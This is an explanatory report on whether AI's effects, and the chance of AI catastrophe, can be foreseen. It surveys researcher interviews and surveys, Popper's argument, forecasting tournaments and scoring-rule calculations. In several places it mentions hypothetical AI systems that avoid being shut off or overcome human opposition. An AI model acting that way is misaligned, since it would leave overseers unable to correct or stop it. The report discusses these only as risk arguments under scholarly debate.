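# Can the Consequences of AI Be Foreseen? Researchers' Objections to AI Risk Warnings, and the Replies

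## What the dispute is about and who takes part

For more than sixty years, some scientists have warned that machines able to learn could do great harm that their makers never intended. The gravest warnings are of AI catastrophe, meaning human extinction or harm on a comparable scale caused by AI. Many AI researchers reject these warnings, often on the general grounds that nobody can foresee what a transformative technology will do, and that people make such a technology safe by building it and learning from its faults. Others agree that foresight is poor but conclude that people must therefore start preparing before any harm appears. Foresight here means knowing something useful about a technology's effects before they occur, whether or not anyone can state it as a probability.

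### The objection in researchers' own words

In February and March 2022 Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers about the future of their field. According to the project's page, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML, two of the field's main conferences, and took the other five on recommendation. Eighty-three later agreed to share anonymised transcripts. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* contains the first eleven released, from paid conversations of 40 to 60 minutes each. Gates asked when very capable AI would arrive, then presented the arguments that highly intelligent systems will fail to pursue exactly what their designers intended (the alignment problem) and that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off.

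In *Interview with cvgig, on 3/24/22*, a computational neuroscientist objected that the consequences of AI are hard to foresee. Speaking about the world in fifty years, the neuroscientist said, "I always have trouble speculating with things like this," and thought prediction would prove "way harder than people tend to be willing to extrapolate." The neuroscientist didn't think fast growth in AI abilities showed what would come next, because any curve that eventually flattens looks exponential at first, and each small advance takes so much work that progress could stop at any of the remaining steps.

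It is harder to establish how many of the 97 thought this way. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that some objections to the alignment argument arose from the inherent uncertainty of the future, but gives no number. The closest figure is for uncertainty about when artificial general intelligence (AGI, which in these conversations loosely meant a system able to do any present human job) would arrive. Three quarters of the interviewees said at some point that it would arrive eventually, and 28% of that group were quite uncertain when and gave a very wide range.

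The view that one must build first is clearer in the interviews. Fifty-five interviewees at some point called the alignment argument valid and 58 at some point disputed it, so at least 18 did both in a single conversation. Those who disputed it often said that developers would solve such problems in the normal course of building AI, or that they would test systems and catch the faults before release. Shermohammed and Gates caution that the "normal course" category groups very different answers together. Some of those who did not want to work on alignment said they would first need to see examples of the problem in current systems. Trötzmüller and Gates later turned the most frequent objections into an interactive guide with replies, *AI Safety Arguments*, which has a separate page on testing before deployment.

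These numbers do not measure the share of the whole field that holds either view. Gates's invitation did not mention AI safety, which helps, but Gates has acknowledged that the response rate was very low and that this biased the sample toward friendly people. One person assigned most of the labels, without blinding, and the interviewer belonged to the alignment community and sometimes argued back. Many of the opinions also seem to have been easy to change, since about half of those who answered a follow-up five to six months later reported a lasting effect on their beliefs. The conversations took place about eight months before ChatGPT was released, when the impressive system Gates could point to was GPT-3.

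### Four things one might try to foresee

The claim that nobody can foresee the consequences of AI conflates at least four questions: what AI will be able to do, when it will be able to do it, what society will do with it, and whether it will end in catastrophe.

The neuroscientist had trouble speculating but answered all four questions, with very uneven confidence, and was agnostic about little except the date. The interviewee thought general AI was "very unlikely" to come from the methods of 2022, and that it was more than fifty years off but "too far in the future" for a good estimate. The interviewee was fairly sure that society would have radically different technology but "the same news with a different veneer", with people no kinder or crueller to one another than before. The interviewee also thought society might well collapse, but that climate change, a pandemic or nuclear war was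 much more likely to cause this than AI.

The same neuroscientist "completely" agreed that highly intelligent systems would miss their designers' intentions, and said one reason for concern was that "we don't understand what these algorithms are doing at all." In one conversation, they used poor understanding both as a reason not to extrapolate and as a reason to worry. The neuroscientist would have worked on the problem given "huge evidence of the near advent" of general systems, or signs that their own research was adding to the danger.

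People who do worry about AI are also more confident in some claims than in others. In AI Impacts' *Summary of an interview on the strength of the evidence*, an anonymous alignment researcher was 95% confident that AI systems would become good enough at planning to seriously marginalise humans. But the researcher considered the evidence for AI risk weaker and more speculative than what usually justifies expensive policy, and accepted the case for AI risk partly because the counterarguments seemed weak. Safety specialists also disagree about how AI will reach human level. In *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews with 17 of them, many expected the first human-level AI to be a larger, somewhat modified version of present language models, while a handful thought it would take bigger breakthroughs.

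A claim that AI's future is unforeseeable needs to specify what cannot be foreseen. People may be able to predict what an AI system will do without knowing when it will be built, and they may forecast its capabilities well without knowing how it will affect society.

### Wiener and Samuel, 1960

The dispute dates back to at least May 1960, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, published "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation" in *Science*. Wiener rejected the popular assumption that a machine can produce only what its maker put into it, citing among other examples a checkers program that had learned to beat its own author. He also argued that machines act faster than people can think, so by the time operators understand what a machine is doing and want to stop it, it may already have finished. He concluded that anyone who starts such a machine should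 be sure that the purpose built into it is the one they really want.

Arthur Samuel of IBM, who wrote the checkers program, replied in *Science* in September, with the word "refutation" in his title. He argued that a machine has no will and carries out the intentions of its programmer. In his view, apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that did not go in, and even a program that learns does so by rules that a person wrote.

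Wiener based his warning on people's poor foresight, whereas Samuel offered reassurance on the ground that programmers know what they have put into a machine. Today's sceptics often give the opposite reason for reassurance, that nobody knows enough to be alarmed. Samuel's premise is weaker now because, in a system that learns from data, people write the training procedure and not the behaviour. They often cannot explain the behaviour afterwards, which was the neuroscientist's complaint. Samuel's point about will is a separate matter, and Wiener's argument did not require the machine to have a will.

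For a long time the disagreement made little practical difference. In *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI*, Krakovna (2015) relayed a review by the writer Scott Alexander, who compared statements by sceptical and worried researchers and found that they recommended nearly the same thing. Both groups thought human-level AI was far off, with no obvious path to it. Both opposed bans and were content for a few bright people to start working on the problem. This agreement depended on the belief that human-level AI was far off. In 2023, after ChatGPT's release, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. From then on, how much anyone could foresee bore directly on whether to stop.

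### What 4,260 researchers worry about

Gates's sample was small. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) at University College London surveyed a much larger group of people who had posted AI papers to an online repository between January 2020 and February 2024. They found 165,226 such authors, emailed a random sample of 99,516, and kept the survey open from 20 June to 22 July 2024. Their reported response rate of 7.6% matches the number who started the survey, but the 4,260 responses they analysed come from about 4% of those invited. Roughly three quarters of the respondents worked in universities or research organisations.

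The central, open-ended question was "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The team read the 3,718 written answers and sorted them by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Malicious use came first with 10.6%, followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk, which covered fears of catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI, received 3.4%. Most respondents (87%) thought AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier official survey. The two groups differed less on specific harms, and both put disinformation, use of data without consent and cybercrime at the top.

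O'Donovan and colleagues read the 3% figure as a corrective to the prominence of existential risk in media and policy. It does show that extinction is not most researchers' main worry. But the ranking depends on how the answers are grouped. "Alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) are counted separately. Adding them to existential risk gives at most 12%, which would rival malicious use for first place, though by no means everyone in those groups had catastrophe in mind. The question also asked only for each researcher's greatest worry, so the answers don't show how many think a catastrophe is possible. A researcher could put the chance at one in ten and still write "misinformation", because it is already happening.

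About half of the respondents (51%) agreed that AGI is inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who agreed were more likely to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% against 1%) and much less likely to name hype (2% against 10%).

The team deliberately asked for opinions, not predictions. They object to a 2023 survey that asked 2,778 AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. In their view, asking this treats researchers as having privileged access to the future, hides the uncertainty and diversity normal in science, and leaves no room for other ways of framing risk. They also cite a finding from the sociology of technology that the people closest to a technology tend to be less certain about it than those one step removed. Katja Grace, who has led the series that includes the survey, addresses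 questions about its method in *FAQ* (2025). The complaint about hidden diversity seems fairer as a criticism of a headline average than of the full spread of answers, which would show how much researchers disagree.

Not asking researchers for predictions limits what their answers can show. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam, who did most of the coding, wrote that the value of the answers "lay not in their predictive power" but in what they revealed about current perceptions of risk. If so, the 3% is evidence that few researchers have catastrophe foremost in mind, not that catastrophe is unlikely.

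### What a forecast is, and how to grade one

People who study forecasting have argued for asking for probabilities anyway. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the economist Ezra Karger argued that without a set of probabilities to refer to, people find it much harder to discuss their policy disagreements. His model was the regular expert forecasts of inflation that economists have collected since the 1960s.

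A forecast here means a statement about the future that is precise enough to score later, usually with a probability or a date. Suppose a town is about to open a bridge, and 10 of 100 earlier bridges of the same design had to close for repairs within a year. Those 100 bridges are the *reference class*, the set of past cases a forecaster uses to estimate how likely a new event is. One engineer uses them to make a *probability forecast* of 10% for a closure. A second engineer, who distrusts the builder, says 40%.

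A *scoring rule* grades each forecast once the year is over. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability *p* and the outcome *o*, or (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A lower score is better because it means the forecast was closer to the outcome.

| Forecast of closure | Score if the bridge stays open | Score if it closes |
|---|---|---|
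| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| 40% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

A single bridge is weak evidence of which engineer forecasts better, because the one with the worse estimate gets the better score if the bridge happens to close. Over a hundred new bridges with ten closures, a forecaster who always says 10% has an average Brier score of 0.09, and one who always says 40% averages 0.18. In general, if the event happens with frequency *q* and the forecaster always gives it probability *p*, the average score is *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*², which is smallest when *p* equals *q*. Forecasters therefore do best by stating what they believe. The logarithmic score, −ln of the probability given to the actual outcome, has the same property but penalizes misplaced certainty far more. Someone who gave an event no chance gets an infinitely bad score if it occurs, while the worst possible Brier score is 1.

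AI catastrophe does not fit this scheme well, because people disagree about which past cases resemble it and nobody can average scores over many extinctions. Foresight includes more than forecasting, however. Avin, who has surveyed methods for exploring AI futures, holds that no tool reliably predicts the future of AI, but that these methods can still reduce surprises by widening the range of futures people consider.

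### Three positions

Sceptics about forecasting, among them the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, say that nobody can estimate the chance of AI catastrophe well enough to base policy on the estimate. Advocates of *build and learn* think developers make AI safe mainly by building systems, finding their faults and fixing them. Advocates of *early preparation* want research, rules or restraint before anyone has observed the harm. Some of them, like Scott Alexander in his dispute with the economist Tyler Cowen, see poor foresight as a reason to prepare early.

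The positions overlap, and one person can hold two of them. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (Cotra and Narayanan), Ajeya Cotra attributes to Narayanan the idea that systems such as self-driving cars have to encounter failures in real conditions to learn from them. On that view, real-world testing also slows AI down, because developers must wait for the data and the public may not want to be test subjects.

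## The argument that future knowledge and its effects cannot be predicted

In the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, the philosopher Karl Popper put the claim that nobody can foresee the future into a form precise enough to check. The book argues against Marx and others who believed that history follows laws towards a fixed end, a belief Popper called historicism. He thought the body of the book, whose main arguments he had worked out by 1935, showed only that historicism was a poor method, so he used the preface to try to refute it.

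### Popper's premises

A blog essay on the preface, *Can we predict the future course of history?*, sets out the five steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. Therefore no scientific theory of historical development can serve as a basis for predicting history.
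5. Therefore historicists are pursuing a misconceived aim.

The argument depends almost entirely on step 2. Popper found it convincing in itself that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow." If someone in 1957 could have explained how the internet would work, they would already have had that knowledge, so it would not have been a future discovery. Popper admitted that this was not a logical proof, but he said he had one, published in 1982, that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Roughly, a machine that worked out now what it will conclude next year would already have reached that conclusion, so the conclusion would no longer be next year's. A better-informed outsider could still predict what the machine will conclude, but humanity as a whole has no such outsider.

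Popper also explained why astronomers can predict eclipses when, in his view, nobody can predict revolutions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that science typically makes conditional predictions, of the form "if X takes place, then Y will take place". Scientists get an unconditional prediction ("Y will take place") only by adding a statement that the conditions hold. He thought this works over long periods only for systems that are isolated, stationary and repetitive, which are rare and include the solar system but not human society.

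### Deutsch on prediction and prophecy

The physicist David Deutsch took the argument further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). According to Zender's summary in *The Unknowable Future*, Deutsch uses "prediction" for a conclusion that follows from a good explanation, and "prophecy" for a claim to know what nobody can yet know. He considers an explanation good if people can't easily vary it without spoiling its account of the facts. He holds that nobody can use such an explanation to predict the outcome of a process that new knowledge will significantly affect, or even the probability of an outcome.

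One of Deutsch's examples is the physicist Albert Michelson, who declared in 1894 that physicists had already discovered all the more important fundamental laws. Quantum theory and relativity followed soon afterwards. Deutsch thinks that prophecy is also biased towards pessimism, because people can often foresee a problem before anyone has found the solution. This seems right, but people also overlook dangers. The physics that Michelson did not foresee led to nuclear weapons as well as semiconductors.

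### What the argument rules out

The argument is strong against anyone who claims to know in advance what a discovery will be. But people can know they will learn something without knowing what it will be. The physicists who built the Large Hadron Collider could not know what they would find, yet they had good reason to expect to learn whether the Higgs boson existed.

Popper wrote that his argument does not rule out predicting that certain developments will take place under certain conditions, and that it applies to history only as far as the growth of knowledge influences it. Whether people can foresee constraints, trends and dangers is therefore a separate question.

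Predictions based on physical constraints hold up best against this argument. Known physical laws limit what any later invention can do, and they can also show that something is possible long before anyone can build it. The engineer Eric Drexler called the study of such possibilities "exploratory engineering". In a passage quoted in Robin Hanson's *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias, Drexler gives the example of Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, who showed about a century ago that rockets could carry people beyond the Earth, without needing to know who would build them or when.

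*Trends* are less secure because they can reverse when conditions change. Popper distinguished a trend, which is a fact about a particular period, from a law, which holds universally. He objected to treating trends as laws, though he did not deny that trends exist or that observing them is useful. Trend extrapolation, which means forecasting by continuing a measured trend at its past rate, therefore needs some reason to think that the trend's causes will persist. With such a reason it can still give useful forecasts, but it cannot show that an outcome is inevitable, as historicists wanted.

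People can foresee a danger without being able to predict whether the disaster will happen. Drexler (2009), in *Knowledge Spreading*, pointed out that carbon stays in the atmosphere for a long time, whereas sulfur pollution rises and falls with the rate of emission. Anyone who knows this can see a danger in continued carbon emissions without knowing which energy technologies people will invent, although whether severe warming happens depends partly on those inventions.

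A warning about AI can have the same conditional form: if people build a system with certain abilities and goals, it will do great harm. Popper's argument does not exclude such a warning, but it does give sceptics their best reply, which is that those who give it have no theory of AI as well tested as atmospheric chemistry. If the dangerous systems will come from methods that nobody has discovered yet, then detailed claims about those systems' goals are claims about future knowledge. To avoid this objection, a warning has to rest on features that any sufficiently capable system would share, however people build it.

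The same argument also counts against reassurances about AI. Some of Gates's interviewees expected developers to solve the alignment problem along the way, which is a rather optimistic prediction about what people will discover.

### Why social effects may be harder to foresee than capabilities

Popper's argument concerns new knowledge, but a related argument applies even if AI researchers discover nothing more. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that the social effects of a powerful technology emerge from complex interactions between the technology and people, so nobody can predict them from the technology alone. They think the effects of AI in three to five years are "anyone's guess" even if only today's capabilities spread. They say the development of capabilities is more predictable.

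The guide explains an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. In it, Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products, the decision to use them, and their wider spread through society. People and institutions shape what happens at every stage after the first. Their historical example is electricity, which did little for measured productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station. The gains came once factory owners had redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers. Even a perfect understanding of the dynamo would not have been enough to predict the delay or these changes.

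Narayanan and Kapoor's recent examples are about chatbots. They say most observers did not expect AI companions to become so common, or foresee some harms of *sycophancy* (a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them), such as the delusional episodes that the press calls "AI psychosis". Many people did predict that AI would soon be used to manipulate elections, but in Narayanan and Kapoor's view in 2025 this had not happened. They also cite Daniel Kokotajlo, later a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, who in 2021 described what the next five years would look like. They found his account of the technology "eerily accurate" but his account of its social effects wrong even in direction, which he conceded.

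These cases fit the claim, but they are few, and Narayanan and Kapoor chose them after the events. They also seem to judge the cases by different standards. In a footnote, they acknowledge that many people, themselves included, had already discussed mental-health problems involving chatbots, but they say that anticipating such problems in general is different from predicting which ones will emerge and how to avoid them. That distinction is fair, but by that standard the companions were a surprise only in their details. Joseph Weizenbaum, who wrote the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, warned in 1976 that people quickly became emotionally involved with it. The election warning was equally general, and its failure to come true by 2025 does not show that it never will.

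How detailed a warning needs to be depends on its purpose. A general warning that chatbots could harm vulnerable users is enough to justify studying the problem, but a regulator deciding which feature to forbid needs more detail. Narayanan and Kapoor say unpredictability makes AI a harder problem for policymakers, and they recommend resilience, the capacity to absorb and recover from harms that nobody predicted.

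They also make social predictions of their own. They expect the economic effects of AI to take decades, and when the *AI 2027* team asked them what 2027 would look like, they answered that it would be much like 2025. So they are claiming that the pace of social change is fairly predictable but its content is not. They compare themselves to someone at the start of the Industrial Revolution, who could usefully have prepared for an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. They accept that their whole thesis might be wrong, and think this is more likely if AI systems become able to improve themselves.

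### Views of history behind the predictions

Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, ask why people with much the same technical information disagree about whether AI will transform society, leaving aside whether it will help or harm. They argue that the disagreement comes from different views of how technology and history develop. They call those who expect a transformation "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics", and divide each camp into a strong and a weak form.

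| | Strong form | Weak form |
|---|---|---|
| Transformationalists | AI will inevitably transform society | AI will probably transform society, if present trends continue and superintelligence is feasible |
| Skeptics | Nobody can make meaningful long-term predictions about technology, or such predictions deserve little priority | Long-term prediction is possible, but transformationalists use the wrong model or rate of growth |

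The inventor Ray Kurzweil is their main example of a strong transformationalist. He grants that each technology grows fast and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but argues that new technologies keep taking over from old ones, so overall progress stays exponential. The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a weak transformationalist. The forecaster Theodore Modis is a weak skeptic who thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. The philosopher Margaret Boden is a strong skeptic. The economist Daron Acemoglu, who limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years, is in practice a strong skeptic too.

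In this scheme, a strong skeptic doubts prediction but need not be confident that AI will disappoint. The neuroscientist in Gates's interviews mixed the two positions, distrusting speculation but still making a long-term prediction about when general AI would arrive.

According to Fisher and Severini, everyone in the dispute has to answer three questions, openly or by assumption, and science cannot prove any of the answers:

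- *Can people build a non-biological intelligence, and would they know if they had?* Some philosophers hold that real intelligence can only be biological.
- *Over what period can one sensibly predict technology?* Kurzweil reasons from the whole history of the universe, while Acemoglu stops at a decade.
- *Will progress speed up, stay steady or stagnate?* This depends on whether innovations (I) arrive faster than the bottlenecks (B) that hold progress back. If I > B, each advance makes the next one cheaper and growth accelerates. If I = B, growth is steady. If I < B, it slows.

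Such predictions have been wrong in both directions, so both camps should be modest. In 1909 the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction and expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet use and expected it to level off at around 72%. Internet use in the United States is now about 92% and still rising.

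Fisher and Severini conclude that transformationalists carry a heavy burden of argument, because they need favourable answers to all three questions, and strong transformationalists must be certain of those answers. This seems overstated in places. AI could transform society even if exponential progress did not continue indefinitely, since an S-curve that levelled off well above human ability would be enough. A machine that can do the work would also have much the same effects whether or not it is really intelligent. Evidence bears on the third question more than the word "philosophical" suggests, just as data on internet use bore on Modis's curve. Fisher and Severini cite an estimate by economists that research productivity halves about every 13 years. This is evidence for stagnation, though it is weaker if AI systems come to do much of the research.

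Fisher and Severini also argue that predictions about AI can change what happens, a point that neither Popper nor Deutsch relies on. States and companies that believe AGI is inevitable have a strong incentive to build it first. If AGI does become inevitable, Fisher and Severini say, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

### Easy calls and hard calls

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of AI catastrophe, accept much of the case against prediction. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they distinguish "hard calls" about the future from "easy calls". Saying when something will happen, who will do it and in what order is a hard call, according to a passage in *Book review* on the site GreaterWrong. One kind of easy call is recognising that the laws of physics allow something.

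Another kind of prediction concerns where a process will end. Quirk, in *Is It Cringe To Believe AI Will Kill Us All?*, quotes two examples from Yudkowsky and Soares. Nobody knows which numbers a lottery will draw, but a person who buys one ticket will almost certainly not win. Nobody can calculate where each molecule of an ice cube will be ten minutes after it falls into hot water, but the ice will melt. The end can be predicted without knowing the path because almost all paths lead to it. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if anyone builds a superintelligent AI, almost all paths lead to extinction. The title of their book is a conditional prediction of the kind that Popper allowed.

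For this to be an easy call, several things would have to be true once people had built such a system. Nearly every training method they might realistically use would have to give it goals that conflict with human survival. The system would have to be able to overcome human opposition. Both of these would have to hold on almost every path, including those where people notice trouble and change course.

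Suppose these conditions hold on paths with a combined probability of at least 1 − *d*, and that on those paths catastrophe follows with probability at least 1 − *e*. Then the probability of catastrophe is at least (1 − *d*)(1 − *e*). If *d* and *e* are both 0.05, this minimum is about 0.90, and one can conclude that catastrophe is likely without knowing which path history will take. If *d* is instead 0.5, the minimum falls below one half, and knowing the path becomes important.

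We can be confident that a lottery ticket will lose because a draw of six numbers from 49 has 13,983,816 possible results and a ticket covers only one. We can be confident that ice will melt in a glass of water because thermodynamics, which physicists have tested extensively, explains why it does. Nobody can count the goals an AI might acquire the way we can count lottery results, and training does not pick goals at random. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore need a separate argument to show that almost all paths end badly. The ice cube example shows only that such a prediction is possible in principle.

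Critics say the book does not establish this. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* dismisses the case as "a daisy chain of thought experiments" and unexamined premises. Kraus (2025) makes a more moderate complaint, stated in the title *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*. Most people who worry about AI do not find the outcome easy to predict either. Scott Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* that most people in AI safety, himself included, are uncertain and confused.

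Deutsch's argument suggests a deeper objection, which is that people, unlike ice, can study a process that threatens them and invent a way out, and nobody can say in advance what they will invent. Yudkowsky has had an answer since at least 2008, when he pointed out that one can expect a much stronger chess player to win without being able to predict a single move. The weaker player also thinks and adapts, but still loses. So the ability to learn does not make an outcome unpredictable if the other side is sufficiently better at learning.

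But chess has fixed rules and a long record of games showing how often the stronger player wins. Narayanan and Kapoor expect few real-world tasks to resemble it. They think that many limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design, and that keeping AI under control does not seem particularly hard. Their claim about control is also an easy call, in the opposite direction, and it too has to hold on nearly every path.

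## The argument against putting a probability on AI catastrophe

People who think it is hard to predict whether AI will be catastrophic or safe often estimate the probability of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that, given current evidence, governments should not base policy on these estimates. They accept that a unique event can have a probability, and they don't object to researchers or companies making such forecasts for their own use.

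### What a probability can rest on

Narayanan and Kapoor think people who put a probability on AI catastrophe should have to give evidence for it, just as they would if they announced an 80% chance that aliens would land within ten years. A government owes an explanation to the people it restricts. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view of liberal democracy, the state should not limit freedom because of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject." Their example is a restriction on releasing AI models openly, which would harm the people and companies that benefit from open models. They think a forecaster can convince a sceptic only by drawing on past cases, a theory, or the forecaster's own judgement.

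Insurers estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, who form the driver's reference class. The estimate might vary by 20% depending on which data they choose, which is good enough for selling insurance. Political events fit their reference classes more loosely. Philip Tetlock, the psychologist whose research gave rise to the term "superforecasting", has said that a Greek exit from the euro could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. For extinction by AI, people have suggested the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these helps estimate how likely people are to build superintelligent AI or to lose control of it. They admit that extinction by AI differs from the other cases only in degree, since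 no event has one correct reference class.

A theory can sometimes supply a probability when there are no past cases, as it does with asteroids. Nobody has observed an impact large enough to threaten humanity, but astronomers have recorded thousands of small ones and can extrapolate from the relation between an impact's energy and its frequency. They can then use physics and data from nuclear tests to estimate how much energy would raise enough dust to darken the sky and ruin agriculture worldwide. Together these give the probability of such an impact. The method works because the system is purely physical. The nearest equivalent for AI is estimates of how much computation a human-level system would need, based on guesses about the brain. Those guesses are much less reliable than the physics of impacts, and they have no bearing on whether people would lose control of the system.

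A reader of the essay also pointed out that astronomers can estimate how dangerous asteroids would be if people did nothing, then work out how much a defence would reduce that danger. AI has no such baseline, because people build it and companies make it more controllable as part of making it useful. A single probability of AI catastrophe therefore mixes the danger with a guess about how people will respond. To judge a given measure, a policymaker needs the probability of catastrophe both with and without it.

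The remaining option is judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor think a forecaster who relies on it still needs cases or a theory, and merely avoids explaining how those led to the number. Forecasters also have to allow for the chance that their own model is wrong, and they can't calculate that chance from any model.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows how far such judgements differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that it ran from June to October 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT. The participants were 89 experts, some of them on AI, and 80 superforecasters, people who had forecast accurately in earlier tournaments. They made forecasts, wrote down their reasons and tried to persuade one another, and those who succeeded received money. On the question about AI, "extinction" included any fall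 in the world's population below 5,000.

| Probability of extinction by AI by 2100 | Lower quartile | Median | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25% | 3% | 12% |
| Superforecasters | close to 0 | 0.38% | 1% |

Narayanan and Kapoor consider this the best exercise of its kind, but they note that the experts' upper quartile is at least a hundred times the superforecasters' lower quartile. They also read the reasons participants gave and found mostly speculation that anyone might offer, such as that an AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold.

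The organisers, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion. They suspect that people looked for evidence to confirm what they already thought because no result would soon show whether they were right. The strongest believers in AI risk gave especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not the near future, and they overestimated how worried the other participants were.

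Doubts about whether powerful AI would arrive explain only part of the disagreement. In a survey after the tournament, participants gave new estimates, assuming that AI able to replace human labour cheaply would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1% and the experts' from 2% to 6%, narrowing the gap from ninefold to sixfold.

The wording of a question can matter even more than who answers it. When the institute asked college graduates for the chance of extinction by AI as a percentage, their median answer was 2%. In a follow-up, it showed them examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and asked for a "1 in X" chance. The median fell to 1 in 30 million. This is a reason to put less trust in a survey average of 2% or 3%, although the institute ran the comparison only on the public, so it doesn't show that specialists are equally suggestible.

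Even if forecasters disagree widely, some of them could be right. But to use their estimates, a government would need a way to tell which forecasters are right.

### Can anyone measure skill at rare events?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records, the obvious way to judge forecasters, fail for rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. These probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always reports the true probability. G does too, except that G reports 1% for anything less likely than that, and so overstates those risks. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take before F had a 95% chance of outscoring G.

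They answer that it would take about a hundred million forecasts by the logarithmic score and about a trillion by the Brier score. The two forecasters differ on only a fraction ε of events, where ε is G's floor of 0.01. On those events F's average advantage is of order ε by the logarithmic score and ε² by the Brier score, so over all events it is of order ε² or ε³. Each forecaster's score also varies by chance from one event to the next, with a variance of about 0.1. The number of forecasts has to be of order 1/ε⁴ or 1/ε⁶ before the chance variation in the average shrinks below F's advantage. They conclude that nobody could detect a forecaster who systematically overestimates rare risks.

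These numbers depend heavily on F and G forecasting *different* events. Most of the chance variation comes from one forecaster getting a luckier set of events than the other. If both answer the same questions, as tournament competitors often do, they share that luck and it cancels out when their scores are compared.

The calculation below is this report's own. It keeps the assumption that true probabilities are uniform, gives both forecasters the same independent questions, and uses the normal approximation for the total score. Take a question with true probability *p* below ε. Under the logarithmic score, F's lead over G is ln(*p*/ε) if the event happens, which is a loss, and about ε − *p* if it does not. The average lead is

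*p* ln(*p*/ε) + ε − *p*,

and averaging this over all *p* between 0 and ε gives ε/4. The variance of the lead is close to *p*(ln(*p*/ε))², which also averages ε/4. On every question with *p* above ε the forecasts are identical and the lead is exactly zero. Over all questions, then, the lead has a mean μ and a variance σ² that are both about ε²/4, or 0.000025.

After *N* questions, F's total lead averages *N*μ, with a standard deviation of σ√*N*. F has a 95% chance of being ahead when the first is 1.645 times the second, which gives

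*N* = 1.645² × σ²/μ² = 4 × 1.645²/0.01² ≈ 110,000.

If every question has a true probability below 1%, the mean and variance are both ε/4, and *N* falls to 4 × 1.645²/0.01, or about 1,100. For the Brier score, the same steps give a factor of 3 instead of 4.

| Design | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Different questions (Narayanan and Kapoor) | 100 million | 1 trillion |
| Same questions, true probabilities from 0 to 1 | 110,000 | 81,000 |
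| Same questions, all true probabilities below 1% | 1,100 | 810 |

The first row gives only orders of magnitude. Including the constant factors, different questions would require about two billion forecasts by the logarithmic score and two trillion by the Brier score, so changing the design makes an even bigger difference than the table shows. The figures in the other rows are a little low because only five or six events would happen among 1,100 such questions, too few for the normal curve to fit well. A Poisson approximation raises both logarithmic figures by nearly 30%.

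Gross exaggeration is even easier to catch. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to each of 300 independent events and none of them happens, the forecaster was either wrong or fairly unlucky, because the chance of that result is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Someone who routinely turns one-in-a-million risks into 1% risks would fail this test. Applying the same test to a forecaster who says one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 events.

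People can measure skill at forecasting rare events, but it takes many questions and some care. In *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules*, Serafini, Naylor and colleagues (2021) compared two imaginary forecasters on 10,000 cases with a true probability of one in 1,000. One forecaster reported the true probability and the other reported a third of it. The researchers counted a forecaster as better only if a confidence interval ruled out a tie. The logarithmic score identified the better forecaster only 30% of the time and the Brier score 21%. The rest of the time, the result was almost always inconclusive.

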